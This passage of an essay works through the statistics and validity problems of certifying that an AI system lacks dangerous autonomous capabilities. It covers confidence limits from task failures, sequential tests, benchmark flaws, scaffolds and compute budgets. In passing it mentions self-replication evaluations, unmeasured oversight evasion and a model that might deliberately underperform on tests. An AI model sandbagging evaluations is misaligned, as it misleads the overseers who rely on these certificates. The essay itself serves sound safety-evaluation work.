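The first two limits are consistent, because a system that completed 5.8% of accounting tasks and nothing else would have an average completion rate of just under 0.5%.

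The third limit is higher because 12 separate limits give the auditor 12 chances to be wrong. If the system's true success rate were 5.8% in every domain, there would be a 46% chance that it failed every task in at least one domain, and an auditor who certified each such domain would often be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 12 limits. To bring the corrected limit down to 1%, the auditor would need log(0.05/12) / log(0.99) tasks per domain, which rounds up to 546, or 6,552 tasks in all. Timing one expert on each task would take about 130 years of working time.

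An auditor can avoid the correction by committing in advance to sign only if the system fails every task in all 12 domains. The auditor would then sign a false certificate only if the system failed every task in a domain where its true success rate was above the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. The 5.8% limit would hold in all the domains at once, and 299 tasks per domain would lower it to 1%. But a single success in any domain would prevent the auditor from certifying any of them.

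### A low rate over many attempts

Whether a 0.5% success rate amounts to inability depends on how often people use the system. Over 1,000 independent attempts at tasks from the same population, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The 600 failures are therefore compatible both with a system that would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts and with one that would never succeed.

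An auditor might instead want to certify that the chance of any success in the next *N* attempts is below 5%. Combining the two calculations gives the number of failures needed:

failures needed = *N* × log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58 *N*

So the auditor needs about 58 failed tasks for each future attempt the certificate covers. The 600 failures cover ten attempts, and covering 1,000 would take about 58,400 failures. Certifying a model with millions of users would take far more failures than any battery of week-long tasks could supply.

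The number of attempts also matters within a single long job. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two early Gemini models on jobs that a self-spreading AI system might need to do. It divided each job into ordered milestones and started the models from a prepared state at each one. On a job with four milestones, both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts a model could be allowed, given such a record, while keeping 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole job is below 1%. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt.

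The answer depends on how much progress the system loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record covers at least 169 attempts, which a computer search extended to 185. If the system keeps the milestones it has already passed, the record covers only 10. Forty failures in total are consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% per milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 0.006%, but the chance of four successes scattered among ten attempts is about 0.8%. A scaffold that saves the system's work can therefore make the same test results much less reassuring.

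Both figures assume that the chance of passing a milestone never rises above the rate measured in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the job. Suppose that one run in ten begins with a plan that suits the system, and that the system passes every milestone in that run and none in the other nine. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates would suggest a 1% chance of passing both, but the real chance is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't check this assumption, or whether the prepared states resemble those a system would reach by itself.

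### A test for absence

Most evaluations assume that a system lacks an ability and look for evidence that it has it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reverses the burden of proof with a test that assumes the system's success rate is at least some threshold *p*₀. The testers run *n* independent trials, count *k* successes, and conclude that the rate is below *p*₀ only if a system at the threshold would rarely succeed *k* or fewer times.

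With a threshold of 1% and a permitted error of 5%, 299 trials are enough if the system never succeeds, 473 if it succeeds once, and 628 if it succeeds twice. With one success, the 600-task battery would therefore support the claim that the average success rate is below 1%, but with two it would not.

Allowing a few successes requires more trials, but it makes a system whose true success rate is below the threshold more likely to pass. The chance that such a system passes is the test's power. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. A test that requires 299 straight failures would pass this system 74% of the time, while one that allows up to two successes in 628 trials would pass it 97% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds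 implied by the reports' policy claims.

They also propose a sequential version, which lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. The testers choose a second rate, *p*₁, low enough to count as absence, and keep a running total that compares the two rates. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for the total after *n* trials with *k* successes:

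total = *k* log(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *k*) log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

With *p*₀ at 1% and *p*₁ at 0.1%, each failure adds about 0.009 to the running total and each success subtracts 2.3, which cancels 254 failures. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, the testers declare the ability absent when the total reaches 2.94 and stop without declaring it absent when the total falls to −2.94. If the system fails every task, the total reaches 2.94 after 326 tasks. A system with a true success rate of 0.1% would need roughly 400 tasks on average, compared with 628 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40% when the ability is truly absent.

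If the system fails every task, the sequential test is no faster than a plan that requires 299 failures in a row. Its advantage is that testing can continue after one success. But the testers have to fix the stopping rule before they begin. If they plan 299 trials but extend to 473 after seeing one success, they will clear a system with a true success rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

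### How far a clean result can move belief

An upper limit doesn't tell an auditor how much to change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this for tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. Given how many tests the evaluators can afford, Kaur works out the most that any single result could shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, and calls this factor the "evidential ceiling". For a clean result, the factor comes from the likelihood ratio:

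likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))ⁿ

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the model produces no harmful output, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. But the likelihood ratio between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 0.05% is only 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the chance of the higher one from 50% to about 43%.

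The same result is much more informative about common harms. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean record shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur correctly points out that this outweighs a single harmful output, but the comparison is easy to misread. Testers would expect about five harmful outputs at 1% and about three at 0.5%, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. An auditor can't use this argument to claim that a system *never* does something, because a single instance refutes that claim.

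Kaur then asks which rates no feasible benchmark could address. If testers can afford *N* independent trials, and want a clean result to change the odds between some rate and half that rate by a factor of at least *F*, the higher rate must be above roughly:

lowest usable rate ≈ 2 log(*F*) / *N*

With 100,000 trials and a factor of only 2, this rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. For anything rarer, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The required factor is larger when releasing an unsafe model would do more harm. A regulator who thinks the two rates are equally likely, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

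Kaur's work concerns harmful outputs, so applying it to autonomy is an inference. The formula requires only yes-or-no results from roughly independent trials, so a completed task can take the place of a harmful output. The 600 failures would change the odds by a factor of about 20 in favour of a 0.5% success rate over a 1% rate, but by only about 1.35 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%. The lowest rate that can be tested in practice is also much higher for autonomy, because running 100,000 prompts is feasible and running 100,000 week-long tasks is not. With 600 tasks, the lowest rate at which failures can shift the odds by a factor of 2 in favour of half that rate rises to about 1 in 430.

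Trials are hard to count when testers repeat the same prompt or task. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. The same problem could arise if testers ran each of the 600 tasks six times. Treating the 3,600 failures as independent would lower the upper limit to 0.08%, but if the system fails a given task for the same reason every time, the repeats add almost no evidence.

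Similar results within a domain have the same effect if the 12 domains are meant to represent a wider range of work. Suppose the correlation between results in the same domain is 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.9. The 600 tasks then count as about 102, and the upper limit on the average success rate rises from 0.5% to 2.9%. Kaur warns that this correction is rough and prefers a model in which the rate varies between domains, which gives a limit of 1.4%. If the system always either passed or failed every task in a domain, the battery would amount to 12 observations, and the system could have mastered up to 22% of domains in the wider range.

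Better tests can provide far more evidence than additional ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a skilled team would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If such a team finds no harmful output, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. Getting the same change from a passive benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. To know that a procedure is this good, testers need to check how often it detects the ability in a model known to have it (a positive control). For week-long autonomous work, the control might be a stronger model using the same scaffold. Such a control wouldn't settle whether the system under test might deliberately underperform.

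### Certifying a whole family of tasks

These calculations treat each domain separately or average over all of them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when results from some tasks can support a claim about an entire family of tasks. They define a capability as a property of how a model responds across the whole family, such as its error rate in each domain or its highest error rate in any domain. The model is a black box, so the testers see only its responses.

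Their positive result concerns average error rates in several domains at once. If the domains have nothing in common, testers can do little better than test each one separately. Estimating the rates in *m* domains to within *ε* then takes on the order of *m*/*ε*² tests. If the domains overlap, the testers can draw tasks from a single shared pool. They weight each result by how much more common that task is in a given domain than in the pool, and reuse it for every domain. The number of tests is then on the order of:

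(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

Here *δ* is the permitted chance of error, and *V*, the χ²-radius, measures how poorly the best possible pool matches the domain it fits worst. For 12 domains with no tasks in common, the best pool has equal shares of each, and 1 + *V* is 12. If each domain were instead an evenly weighted half of the pool, 1 + *V* would be at most 2 for any number of domains. Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithm of *m* is unavoidable, but the logarithm grows slowly.

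The calculation is simpler if the system fails every task. If no task is more than twice as common in any domain as in the pool, no domain's success rate can be more than twice the pool's. After 600 failures on tasks from the pool, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1% for every domain at once. With no overlap between domains, the factor is 12 instead of two, and the limit is about 6%, close to the 5.8% from the first formula. An auditor could therefore need thousands fewer tasks when domains overlap.

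Two domains overlap only if some of the same tasks occur in both, which is different from the correlation between scores that supports the case for general ability. Reconciling two spreadsheets might be part of both accounting and logistics, but accounting and laboratory biology probably share few week-long jobs. But overlap is a fact about the tasks, so an auditor who relies on it doesn't have to assume that a new model resembles older ones.

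#### Worst-case claims

Wu and colleagues' negative result is about claims that cover every task in a family, such as a claim that a model never makes an arithmetic error. They represent each task as a string of *n* binary digits, so there are 2ⁿ tasks, and they represent the model as a small program that outputs 1 on the tasks the model gets wrong. The testers want to estimate the number of wrong answers to within *M*.

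The proof starts with a coin toss. On heads, the model makes no errors, and on tails, it makes errors only on a random block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive tasks. A program needs only two comparisons to recognise such a block, so even a very simple model could behave this way. If the testers try *T* tasks, the chance that any of them falls in the block is at most *T* × (2*M* + 1) / 2ⁿ. When this bound is no more than a quarter, the testers will usually see a perfect record whichever way the coin landed. Any estimate they then give of the number of errors is off by more than *M* in one of the two cases. More elaborate strategies, including choosing each task based on earlier results, don't help.

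The result is about certifying near-perfect performance, while an inability certificate is about near-total failure. The same proof applies to both, because it depends only on how many tasks make the program output 1, not on whether a 1 means an error or a success. If a 1 means success, the proof compares a system that never succeeds with one that succeeds on a hidden block of tasks. With 600 tests, the block could make up one in every 2,400 tasks, and the testers would still miss it at least three-quarters of the time. In a family of 2⁴⁰ tasks, or about 1.1 trillion, that is more than 450 million tasks that the system can do.

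This is consistent with the upper limits, since one in 2,400 is about 0.04%, well below the 0.5% limit from the 600 failures. The failures still support the claim about the success rate, but they alone can't show that the system fails on every task of a stated kind unless the testers try nearly all the tasks.

In practice, though, the result limits what we can conclude from failures less than what we can conclude from successes. In the proof, a right answer is as easy to produce as a wrong one. In real work, a system can fail in countless ways, but completing a week-long job takes skills that would normally show up in other jobs too. A strong model could plausibly fail every test and still succeed at a group of untested tasks if its developer trained it intensively on one subject, or trained it to refuse everything else. This is much less plausible for a model that struggles to write a coherent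 page.

Wu and colleagues say that assumptions about the model's structure could make certification possible, and give parity functions as an example. A parity function picks out certain digits of its input and outputs whether the number of 1s among them is odd. Any two different parity functions give different outputs on exactly half of all inputs. If testers know that a model computes some parity function, ten random inputs have a more than 99.9% chance of exposing an error if it computes the wrong one.

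Certifying inability would require a similar assumption about how abilities group together. Suppose that any system able to do one task in a domain could do at least a tenth of the tasks in it. Such a system would have at most about a 0.5% chance of failing 50 randomly chosen tasks, so 50 failures would be strong evidence that a system couldn't do any task in the domain. Defenders of broad batteries believe something like this, and the correlations between benchmarks give it some support. But the 600 failures can't establish the assumption, because a system with isolated abilities could produce the same record.

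### The missing task population

All of these positive results assume that the testers know which population they are sampling from. Wu and colleagues state that they assume the evaluator has full knowledge of the task family, and they leave other cases to future work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses a term from the testing theorist Kane, who argued that almost every interpretation of a test score involves some "universe of generalization" beyond what the testers observed.

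*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. NIST compared 22 language models and found wider confidence intervals for generalised accuracy, because the calculation has to allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

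Benchmark designers seldom sample from a defined population. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 17.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed used random or stratified sampling, and 27.0% used convenience sampling (taking whatever tasks were easy to get). If testers assembled the 600 tasks that way, the 0.5% limit has no clear meaning, even if the tasks look representative.

A system's success rate can depend heavily on which population of tasks is sampled. For example, a system might always succeed at one kind of job and fail at everything else. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the population that testers sample from, 600 random tasks will miss it 55% of the time. The upper limit of 0.5% that testers would infer from 600 failures is correct, since the true success rate is 0.1%. But a company that used the system mainly for that kind of job would see it succeed most of the time. Kaur argues more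 generally that finding no successes on the test distribution puts no upper limit on the success rate in deployment unless something links the two distributions.

An auditor can make the limit meaningful by naming a population that someone could list, such as every fixed-price project that clients posted on a particular freelance site in 2026. The auditor could draw 600 of those projects at random and, if the system failed them all, certify a success rate below 0.5% on such projects under the test conditions. Nobody could do the same for all autonomous work, because there is no list of such jobs to sample from and no agreed way to weight them. A month of bookkeeping, for example, might count as one job or as thirty. New kinds of work also appear as people find out what AI systems can do. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined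 until someone specifies the tasks, their distribution and the resources allowed. The same is true of a claim that a system lacks broad autonomy, if "broad" is supposed to cover every kind of work.

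## Whether the tasks in a battery represent autonomy

An auditor who tested a system on 600 projects drawn at random from a freelance site would know exactly which population of tasks the sample represented. It could still be unclear whether the system's failures showed a lack of autonomy. The system might fail because a project required a week of working alone, or because the client wanted the result in an obscure file format.

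Whether a battery's tasks represent autonomy is a question of construct validity, which psychologists split into several parts when they began testing properties they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the property. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of other properties. It has criterion validity if its scores match an outside standard, which for autonomy would be performance in real work. Some researchers call criterion validity predictive or ecological validity.

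### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, reports how often designers of language-model benchmarks check these things. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow the list to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed the final 445.

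| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

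The percentages are rough, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The percentages also cover only academic conference papers from 2018 to 2024, not the private tests that companies use to assess autonomy, which may be better or worse.

Even so, the review identifies problems that an autonomy battery could easily share. It found that 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as any definition of autonomy would be. About four in five benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, which is hard to do for loosely specified work. The review also gives an example of how a convenient source of tasks can bias a test. Contest problems written for people without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so scores on them wouldn't predict how a model performs with larger numbers. Autonomy testers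 may similarly favour jobs that a person can finish without asking anyone for information, because those are the easiest to set up.

### Missing parts and missing domains

The imaginary battery of 600 week-long tasks tests whether a system can work without help for up to a week, across 12 domains. It tests another part of autonomy, the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, only if the tasks differ enough from the system's training data, and an outside auditor may not be able to find out whether they do.

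This last gap matters much less for certifying inability than for certifying that a system has broad autonomy. Broad autonomy requires all four parts, so a system that really can't work for a week on familiar tasks lacks it, however well it handles unfamiliar ones.

A missing domain is different, because a system that fails in all 12 tested domains might succeed in a thirteenth, and that success might be enough to cause harm. An auditor checking content validity should therefore concentrate on whether the battery leaves out any kind of dangerous work.

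*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of check on public benchmarks, using a language model to match 194,955 questions to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

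The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Prandi and colleagues found 23 that were popular with five large developers, analysed five of them, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly nine in ten of the questions came from just two benchmarks, an exam covering 57 subjects and a test of social bias. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, which they considered to have little direct relevance to safety, so the collection didn't include the software benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI had used a human-checked version of that benchmark as part of its assessment of autonomy. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

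All six benchmarks also consist of questions, and a model can't demonstrate self-replication by answering a question. Other tests come closer, including the milestone tasks that Google DeepMind gave its early Gemini models in 2024. Prandi and colleagues therefore show only that a developer couldn't use low scores on six well-known question sets to rule out these abilities, except perhaps for a model so weak that it fails questions far easier than the work itself.

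A battery's domains can also be too broad. According to Udinmwen, the agents that OpenAI measured in November 2026 did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference. A battery with a single "AI research" domain would group both kinds of task together. If the testers chose only inference coding, they would conclude that the agents were poor at AI research and miss the checks on training runs, which the agents mostly do well.

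### When something else causes the failure

Scores in Epoch AI's data correlate almost as strongly across benchmark categories as within them, so benchmarks in general have little discriminant validity. A battery meant to measure autonomy probably measures a good deal of general ability too, as latent factor models also suggest.

This isn't necessarily a problem for a certificate of inability. If a system fails week-long accounting tasks because it reasons badly, the failure is still good evidence, because real accounting work requires reasoning too. Failure is weaker evidence when it results from a requirement found only in the test. *Measuring what Matters* reports that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, such as JSON (a way of laying out data for computers), and that the format can itself be difficult for models. The review recommends testing such skills separately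 and allowing retries.

For a week-long task, the testers could give the system a finished, correct piece of work and ask it only to submit it. If the system can't submit it, its failure on the full task is almost no evidence about autonomy. This check is quick because the system doesn't have to do the week's work.

Faulty grading is harder to notice. The best-documented case comes from an audit described in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model then writes its own fix, which is graded automatically by two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that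 nothing else has broken.

OpenAI found several flaws in this method. Some tests were so specific that they could reject a correct fix, some descriptions allowed several interpretations when the tests accepted only one, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

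Of those 500 problems, the later audit covered 138 that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that 59.4% of the 138 problems had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that some of the tests rejected fixes that worked. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

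That is 82 problems, or about 16% of a benchmark that three experts per problem had already checked. If honest work could not pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Reported scores for leading systems were near 80%. Much of the remaining 20% may have been impossible to pass, so these scores did not show that AI still failed a fifth of ordinary software problems.

The figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to benchmarks in general, or even to the rest of this one, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. But an auditor who wants to certify inability relies on exactly this part of a benchmark, the tasks that the system failed. How many of them are likely to be faulty depends on how good the system is. Let *w* be the share of tasks that reject all correct work, and *s* the share of sound tasks that the system passes:

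faulty share of failures = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

If 16% of tasks are faulty, they make up 16% of failures when a system can't do any of the tasks, but about two-thirds when it passes 90% of the sound ones.

Scattered faults do little damage to the imaginary battery. If 16% of the 600 tasks were impossible to pass, about 500 sound failures would remain, and the upper limit on the average success rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.6%. A fault shared by many tasks would be far worse. If one scoring program grades all 50 accounting tasks and rejects correct accounts, the battery contains no evidence about accounting. If the software that runs the agent crashes on the third day of every task, none of the 600 failures is evidence that the system lacks autonomy. If a system fails every task, testers should look for a shared fault before they certify that it lacks broad autonomy.

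The same audit also found the opposite flaw. Leading models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions, a strong sign that the answers had been in their training data. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that general machine intelligence is impossible, treat the drop as evidence that the earlier scores partly reflected leaked answers, though they acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder.

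Neither explanation would have justified a lasting claim of inability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may again come from leaked answers, since the tasks are public. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark too, using an automated process that searches models' attempts and failure records for signs of faulty tasks.

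### Predicting work inside AI companies

Until recently, few data existed for checking whether benchmark scores predict long, independent work in a real organisation. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete tasks that its researchers delegate to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures:

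| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the improvement could come from better models, from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, or from both. The figures also cover only delegated tasks. If researchers keep the work least suited to agents for themselves, the agents would do worse on research as a whole than on the tasks they were given.

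Google's evidence is less detailed but points in a similar direction. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and reports that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Naam compared the two companies' data with predictions made by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model available from any developer on 1 September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

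Naam lists three objections from critics at the end of the post. One is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. This objection has some merit, because the conversion adds its own error to that of the index, and for some models the uncertainty in the index alone changes the task length several-fold. But only a large and consistent error could produce a factor of 33. Errors in METR's human completion times could also contribute, but ErnestScribbler estimates their effect at a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is much too small to explain the gap.

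Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, because those use predictions for the companies' own models.

The remaining objection is that some research tasks are impossible, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea is wrong, and failing them doesn't show any weakness in the agent. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated by fitting METR's logistic curve to the October success rates, treating OpenAI's two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The fit gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the possible ones would be a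 little over half an hour. If 30% were impossible, it would be about an hour and a quarter. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two to five, but that leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Naam is probably right, then, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how reliably agents do ordinary research work. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, so dividing benchmark horizons by a fixed factor might correct for it at one time but not a few months later.

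#### What the gap means for a certificate

A benchmark that overstates ability is reassuring to someone hoping to certify inability. If agents do much worse on messy work than on tidy tasks of the same length, a system that fails the tidy tasks will probably fail the messy work too. The workplace data support METR's practice of treating benchmark results as a rough upper bound, at least for the kind of work AI companies delegate. That support doesn't extend to dangerous jobs that are tidy, such as breaking into a server.

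It would be a mistake to treat the workplace figures as evidence of inability. The 12-minute horizon is the task length at which the agents succeed four times out of five, and the same agents completed about a third of the tasks that would take a person between half a day and a full day. The curve fitted above falls so slowly that, if it kept its shape, it would predict a success rate of about 13% on week-long tasks. Two data points can't support a prediction that far out, but they show that a short 80% horizon is compatible with frequent success on much longer work. The 80% horizon is useful to an employer, who needs to know what length of task an agent completes reliably, but an auditor worried about harm needs to know the length at which it almost never succeeds.

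Workplace data also come from researchers who were trying to get their work done, not to find the agents' limits. If a researcher steps in after an hour to save time, the task presumably does not count as completed without help, although the agent might have finished it alone.

Such data also lack a common standard so far. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, and neither company measures whether a system could work for a month without supervision.

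### Which flaws give false assurance

Critics of benchmarks often cite flaws of all kinds as reasons to distrust scores. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, argue that benchmarks don't show general ability because some answers leaked and some tests reject correct fixes. The leaked answers support their argument, but the rejected fixes count against it, because they mean the models were better than their scores suggested.

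An auditor certifying that a system lacks broad autonomy has to determine whether each flaw in the battery makes the system look more or less capable than it is. A flaw that makes it look less capable can make a dangerous system look safe. Flaws that make it look more capable don't carry that risk, though they may deny the developer a certificate it deserved.

| Flaw | Apparent ability | How to check |
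|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked into the training data | Too high | Ask the model to reproduce reference solutions |
| Tasks tidier than real work | Usually too high | Compare with results on real jobs |
| AI judges that favour long or polished answers | Too high | Have experts grade a sample |
| Tests that reject correct work | Too low | Have experts read the failed attempts |
| Ambiguous instructions | Too low | Have professionals work from the same instructions |
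| Answer format harder than the task requires | Too low | Have the system submit a finished answer |
| A dangerous kind of work left out | Too low, if readers assume the battery covers it | Compare the tasks with a list of harmful jobs |
| Unusually strong professionals timed the hardest tasks | Too low | Compare the professionals' results on the same tasks |

ErnestScribbler couldn't test the last possible flaw without more data from METR. Strong professionals finish quickly, so a task that would take most of their colleagues 20 hours might be listed in the battery as a 10-hour task. A model that completed it would get too little credit, so its estimated time horizon would be too short.

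Flaws that inflate scores can still cause false assurance indirectly. Suppose testers use a stronger model as a positive control, to confirm that their tasks can detect autonomy. If that model passes because it memorised the answers, the testers will believe the tasks are sound even if no system could complete them without having seen the answers. Leaked answers can also distort estimates of progress. If an old model's score was inflated and a new model's wasn't, ability will seem to have grown more slowly than it did, and a safety margin based on that growth will be too small.

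A developer's incentive to find these flaws also depends on the result it wants. A company that wants a high score has good reason to complain about a test that rejects correct work, and such complaints help get tests repaired. But a company that wants to show inability benefits from the fault and has no commercial reason to look for it. The auditor should therefore choose at random which failures to examine. If experts examined 60 of the 600 failed attempts and found that none was caused by a faulty task or grader, the auditor could be 95% confident that such faults explained fewer than 5% of the failures. The 0.5% limit on the system's average success rate would then barely change.

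## Whether a low score shows a lack of ability

Suppose the auditor's random check finds no fault in the tasks or the grading. All 600 failures are then genuine, but each shows only that the model failed with a particular prompt, set of tools, scaffold and computing budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in *Best Practice* (2026) that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it gives little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one.

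*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common ways to raise a model's performance after training. Testers can encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise each other. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training. A certificate based on one configuration therefore covers only that configuration, and a user who adds a tool may have a considerably more capable system.

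### Changing the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted the questions in three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The second makes the model write a complete plan before it starts, and the third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

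On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. ReAct also used a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the gap. The cause matters less to an auditor than to someone comparing scaffolds, because a low ReAct score would understate the model's ability either way.

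The effect is often smaller in coding. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of no more than 8 points in the same model's pass rate, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as others for each solved task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds. This may be partly because people usually supervise these products. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering the user further help, although the tests had no user.

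### Raising the token budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens a system may use on a task. In July 2026, AISI published *More compute, more capability*, an analysis of what happens when testers raise that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five established benchmarks. They also used results from AISI's own cybersecurity tests, in which ten models attempted 71 short hacking exercises and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

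The hacking exercises show that a small token budget can greatly understate a model's ability. The best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For around 8% of the exercises, models succeeded only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

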